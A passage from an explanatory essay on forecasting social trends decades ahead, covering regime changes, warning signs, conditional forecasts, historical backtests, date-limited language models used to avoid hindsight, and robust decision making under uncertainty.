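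A forecaster who knows what would end a trend still needs to estimate how likely that is. Most extrapolations implicitly give a regime change a probability of zero, which is how Roodman's model produced odds of 10⁶⁹ to 1.

A 10 percent chance of a regime change in any decade means a 41 percent chance of at least one in fifty years. The table shows the chance that the outcome falls at least a third below the central forecast. It uses the earlier fifty-year forecast whose error had a standard deviation of 0.2 in logs, and assumes that a regime change halves the final value whenever it comes.

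| Chance of regime change per decade | Chance within 50 years | Chance of a result at least a third too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 41% | 39% |
| 20% | 67% | 63% |

The results depend almost entirely on the number in the first column. Better data on ordinary yearly shocks could change the 2 percent in the first row but would hardly affect the other three rows. Yet forecasters measure those shocks with great care and usually leave out the chance of a regime change.

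The yearly chance of a regime change is hard to estimate when such changes are rare, because fifty years without one are compatible with any chance from 0 to 7 percent. Economists have had some success where regime changes are frequent. In 1989 James Hamilton fitted American output to a model that switches at random between two states, one of growth and one of decline. He estimated that an economy in the growing state had about a 90 percent chance of still being in it three months later. He could estimate this from little more than thirty years of data because they contained several recessions, whereas a century of birth rates may contain only one baby boom.

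A forecaster can get more cases by looking further back. Inayatullah (2012), in *Humanity 3000*, a review of methods for forecasting 500 to 1,000 years ahead, recommends studying the past as far back as one wants to forecast ahead. He doesn't test this advice quantitatively, but a longer record does contain more regime changes. A forecaster could also get more cases by collecting several hundred long series, fitting a trend to part of each, and counting how many trends broke in the following decades. Farmer and Lafond's study of technology costs came close to this, though technology prices may break their trends more or less often than national birth rates do.

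Even with a good estimate of how often trends break, a forecaster would still not know what follows a break. The halving in the example was made up. The economy in Hamilton's model returns to earlier states, but a society that has just industrialized or stopped having large families enters a state for which it has no earlier data.

### Warning signs

Forecasters would benefit from knowing whether a break in a trend was becoming more likely. Ecologists have studied this problem in lakes, forests and fisheries. As one of these systems approaches a tipping point, the forces that restore it after a disturbance weaken, so it recovers more slowly.

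Suppose a fraction *a* of each year's disturbance remains the next year, and each year brings a new random shock with variance *σ*². The variance of the series is then *σ*²/(1 − *a*²). If *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a disturbance takes six and a half years to shrink by half instead of one, and the variance roughly quadruples. Researchers can look for slower recovery and higher variance without knowing the cause. In an experiment published in 2011, ecologists gradually added predatory fish to a small American lake and saw signals like these more than a year before its food web was transformed.

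Social data are much scarcer. An estimate of *a* from twenty yearly values is typically off by 0.15 to 0.2, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 between one twenty-year period and the next could easily be chance. Some regime changes also happen without recovery slowing first. In the first of Kuran's ten-person societies, one person protests until somebody else's threshold drops, so the number of protesters stays constant right up to the revolution.

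Studies that look for warning signs in the run-up to known collapses probably overstate how well those signs predict collapse. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and picked out the ones that collapsed by chance. Many of these still showed the warning signs, because a run of bad luck looks much like the slow recovery from shocks expected near a tipping point.

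False alarms would be common even with a good signal. Suppose a signal gives a warning in 80 percent of the decades that end in a regime change and 20 percent of those that don't. If regime changes happen in one decade out of ten, then 1,000 decades produce 80 correct warnings and 180 false ones. A warning therefore raises the probability of a regime change from 10 percent to 31 percent, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 3 percent. Warnings like these, such as those from Goldstone's state-failure model, are useful to anyone who can prepare easily. Goldstone could count his model's false alarms because he had ranked every country, including the stable ones, but nobody has yet calculated Turchin's Political Stress Indicator for enough stable countries to count its false alarms.

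### Several paths and conditional forecasts

When a forecast allows for a regime change, a single central estimate can be misleading. If half of the plausible futures contain a civil war and half are peaceful, the average is a moderate level of violence that occurs in none of them.

Weather services run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and Turchin (2021), in *Multipath Forecasting*, proposes doing much the same for societies. He fitted a prototype model to American history from the early nineteenth century to the end of the twentieth, then ran it beyond 2020 under different policies. In the model, radicalism spreads from person to person rather like an infection, and some radicals later tire of violence and become moderates who help to suppress it.

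In his 2023 book *End Times*, Turchin projects that if nothing changes, violence will peak in the 2020s, subside as moderates gain ground, and return about fifty years later because the underlying pressures remain. In his projection, raising workers' wages would come too late to prevent the first peak but would prevent the second.

Turchin's range of possible paths is more useful than a single forecast because it lets people see which policies might matter. But a weather service that finds rain in 30 of 50 runs can check every day how often it rained after similar results, while Turchin has far less to check against, since American history since 1800 contains only one civil war. All his paths also come from the same equations, which assume that radicalism spreads like an infection. If it doesn't, every path is wrong. The range would be more informative if some paths came from a model built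 by someone who disagreed with him.

A conditional forecast is a simpler way to separate paths. Suppose a forecaster thinks wages have a 30 percent chance of rising, and that the chance of serious unrest is 10 percent if they rise and 40 percent if they don't. Her overall probability of unrest is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 31 percent. Someone who disagrees can say which of the three numbers they dispute, and if wages do rise, her forecast of unrest is already set at 10 percent. Karl Popper did not object to forecasts of this form.

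Forecasters can also link such questions into a chain. *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking whether a certain number of countries will adopt a safety standard by 2030, and then how widely laboratories will report accidents by 2035 if they do. Each answer arrives in time to correct the next forecast. A reader objected that five links with an 80 percent chance each give the whole chain only a 33 percent chance. The author replied that the links share causes, so multiplying them exaggerates the decline. This is true if each 80 percent ignores the other links. But in a chain of conditional forecasts, each figure should already assume that the earlier steps have happened, and then 33 percent is correct.

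Nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true, so forecasts conditional on rare events mostly go untested. People can also mistake conditional forecasts for advice. If governments tend to raise wages when they fear a revolt, unrest may be more common after wage rises even though the rises reduce it. A published conditional forecast can also affect what governments do, and so may change the outcome it predicts.

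### How many cases a test needs

All of these proposals need testing against a baseline, and the arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose guessing gives the right answer half the time and a method is really right 70 percent of the time. A researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5 percent chance of crediting or blaming a method that only guesses. The number of cases needed is about

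*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.458) / 0.2]² ≈ 47

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates the researcher chose. The 0.5 and 0.458 are the standard deviations of a single result at hit rates of 50 and 70 percent, and 0.2 is the difference between those rates. If the method is right only 60 percent of the time, she needs about 194 cases.

Those cases have to be independent. Testing 25-year forecasts one after another would take 47 × 25 = 1,175 years. Testing 47 countries over the same 25 years is quicker, but a world war or a pandemic affects many of them at once. With a correlation of only 0.1 between any two countries' results, 47 countries provide about as much information as 8 independent ones, and no number of countries could provide more than 10. One more large tournament therefore can't be enough to establish whether theories beat trends over 25 years, and the remaining cases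 have to come from the past.

### Backtests on past societies

Seshat, a databank that Turchin helped to found, records facts about hundreds of past societies in a standard form. This lets researchers test a theory on cases its inventor never considered. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues used Seshat in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* to compare 17 possible causes of the growth of large, complex societies, in more than 100,000 combinations. The best-supported combination was more productive farming and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry.

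This is a far better test than looking at a few hand-picked empires. But when someone tries so many combinations, a few will fit well by luck, so a forecaster would want to check that the best-fitting one also predicts changes in regions not used to choose it.

Missing records are a more serious problem. In 2019 a team used Seshat to argue in *Nature* that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had grown to about a million people. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) reported that 61 percent of the data points on such gods were missing, mostly for smaller populations. The original analysis had treated these gaps as evidence that people did not believe in such gods. In an earlier version of the critique, Beheim, Spicer and Willard (2019) pointed out that a belief is usually older than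 its first record. When they made a small correction for this, belief in these gods appeared before the societies' rapid growth.

The *Nature* team retracted its paper and reported in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* that the main findings survived a corrected analysis with more data. Whoever is right, the dispute shows a difficulty with backtesting forecasts this way. Large states keep records and small societies mostly don't, so the data are thinnest just before the changes a forecaster wants to predict.

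Researchers also have few independent databases to check against. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and data-based research on history, found eight quantitative studies of how social complexity develops, six of which used the same database, Seshat.

### Language models with old training data

A historian who tests a theory by forecasting from 1913 already knows what happened in 1914, and may unintentionally choose cases or settings that give the right answer. An AI language model trained only on text from before 1914 would not have this problem. It could also answer thousands of questions about the following decades in an afternoon.

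Telling a current model to forget what happened doesn't reliably work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. The models did better on questions whose answers they had probably seen in training. Telling them to use only information from before 2023 closed 48 percent of that gap overall, with 91 percent closed for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics. Asking the models to write out their reasoning didn't solve the problem either. Models trained to reason step by step almost never mentioned events after the cutoff, yet they had larger remaining gaps than the others.

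To test whether harder questions explained the gap, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that quarter, had an average Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

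A little hindsight can greatly improve a forecast's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) treats leaked information as moving a forecast part of the way from what the model would have predicted without it towards the actual outcome. Suppose a model would have given an event a probability of 0.3 without the leak, and the event happened. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.49. If the leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.65, the score falls to 0.1225, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. The improvement is largest where the forecast would have been furthest off, so leaks exaggerate accuracy most on surprising events, which include most regime changes.

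Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual check for leaked answers is unreliable. The check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data end, but a model also has more legitimate background knowledge about events close to that date. When Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that none could have memorized, four still showed the pattern that people take as a sign of leaked answers.

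A question used to test a forecaster can reveal its own answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester could already know the answer only if she had died. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10 percent in another, had this kind of flaw. Search tools can also reveal later events. The paper reports that a search for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous during the pandemic.

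The cleanest way to keep hindsight out of a backtest is to train a new model from scratch, using only text written before the period it will forecast. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this with a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2024, and finds that hindsight noticeably improves forecasts of financial returns. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026), however, found that models trained on later data generally forecast past American returns less accurately. This may be because its models work from past returns alone. Later data may teach them how markets behave now, which makes them worse at forecasting a market that behaved differently. If so, knowledge of later events improves backtest results, but relationships learned from later data can worsen them when those relationships did not hold in the period being forecast.

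Long-run forecasts need models trained only on much older text, and in 2026 such models became large enough to hold a conversation. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained one on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. They then used the model to calculate how improbable short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were. The improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

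Talkie's forecasts have not been impressive. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it rates a second world war as unlikely and predicts that in 2026 steamships will link London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in under five days. Much of its training data presumably came from books that were decades old by 1930, so its picture of the world is out of date even for 1930.

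It also contains some information from after its cutoff date. An earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, and the current one has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced how such text gets in. They had filtered their sources by date, but library catalogues often date a journal by its first issue, so the filter missed later volumes of journals founded before 1913. As a result, their model, TypewriterLM, had some information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

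Leaks of this sort are rare. Luo and colleagues tested several such models, and none could correctly describe more than 0.9 percent of events from after its cutoff, even with lenient marking. The bigger problem is that the models retain little about events from before their cutoffs. TypewriterLM could describe and date only 6 percent of these earlier events, and talkie 35 percent. An educated person in 1913 would have been a much better forecaster. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, reasonably call the accuracy of date-limited models a conservative lower bound.

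Better models are likely to follow soon, since talkie's makers estimate they can collect over a trillion tokens of historical text. A good experiment would be to train models with cutoffs in 1900, 1925, 1950 and 1975, and have each forecast the 25 years after its cutoff, once by extending trends and once by applying a theory such as Collins's. Even with thousands of questions, the experiment would cover only four separate periods. The theories would also have come from people who knew how the twentieth century went, even if the models applying them were trained only on text from before the years they forecast.

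### Choosing a plan without a reliable forecast

People sometimes have to build a reservoir or set a pension age before anyone can produce a reliable forecast. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed a method for such cases, now known as robust decision making. It starts from the available plans and asks which would turn out acceptably in a wide range of futures:

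1. The people involved list the uncertain factors, the actions they could take, the models that connect actions to results, and the results they care about.
2. A computer works out how each plan would perform in many plausible futures, often thousands.
3. Analysts calculate each plan's regret in each future, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.
4. They look for what the futures in which a promising plan fails have in common.
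5. They change the plan to deal with those futures, often by choosing a signal that will tell people when to change course, and run the test again.

For example, a city needs a new waterworks, but its planners don't know how many people will live there in fifty years. They can build a large plant, a small one, or a small one with land reserved for an extension. The table gives the total cost in millions, with regret in brackets.

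| Plan | City shrinks | City stays the same | City doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant | 100 (50) | 100 (40) | 100 (0) |
| Small plant | 50 (0) | 60 (0) | 180 (80) |
| Small plant with reserved land | 55 (5) | 65 (5) | 120 (20) |

Reserving land is never the cheapest choice, but its worst regret is 20, compared with 50 for the large plant and 80 for the small one. The city can work this out without assigning probabilities to the three futures. Lempert and his colleagues got a similar result in their example, on economic growth and pollution over the coming century. The plans that held up best set a near-term target and relaxed it if the cost proved too high.

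One objection is that choosing the futures is itself a kind of forecast. If we add a future in which the city grows fourfold, the large plant might cost 200 in total and the small one with reserved land 300. Reserving land now would then have a worst regret of 100, while the large plant's would still be 50, so the large plant would become the best choice. We would include that future only if someone thought it likely enough to matter, and we can't include a future that nobody has imagined.

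The objection is correct, but the method still requires less of a forecaster. With the original three futures, reserving land has a lower expected cost than the small plant if the chance of doubling is above about 8 percent. It also has a lower expected cost than the large plant if that chance is below about 64 percent, whatever the balance between the other two futures. Two demographers who put the chance at 15 and 50 percent can therefore recommend the same plan. They would need to settle their disagreement only if one of their estimates fell outside that range.

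How far ahead to plan is a harder question, because some decisions could affect people for centuries. David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt examined it in a 2025 chapter, "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?". According to *When Decay Meets Stakes*, they found that short-range forecasts can be informative but become fragile when conditions change. Vivalt had earlier found that the results of aid programmes vary so much from place to place that one study is a poor guide to the next. Predictions about a programme can fail when it moves to another country, so they can probably also fail when projected a century ahead.

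The essay proposes a way to measure this. Suppose forecasting skill shrinks at a rate *k* each year and the importance of getting a decision right grows at a rate *g*. The value of acting on a forecast *h* years ahead is then proportional to *e*^((*g* − *k*)*h*). If *g* is 3 percent, a forecast for a century ahead is worth 2.7 times as much as one for today when *k* is 2 percent, but only 0.14 times as much when *k* is 5 percent.

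Tetlock's 25-year study allows a rough estimate of *k*. Between the 10-year and 25-year forecasts, the advantage over the baseline shrank by about 2 percent a year for specialists in nuclear proliferation and by roughly 7 percent a year for forecasts of border changes. If those rates continued, proliferation specialists would still have about a tenth less error than the baseline after a century, while forecasts of borders would have practically no advantage. But each rate is based on only two time horizons and a small number of countries. A steady decline also can't explain why the proliferation specialists had no measurable advantage at five years.

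The formula also counts a bad forecast as useless, but acting on one can do lasting harm. The essay therefore recommends keeping long-run commitments reversible unless the forecasting method behind them has passed tests on shorter-term questions. The city that reserved land is doing something similar, since it can sell the land if nobody comes.
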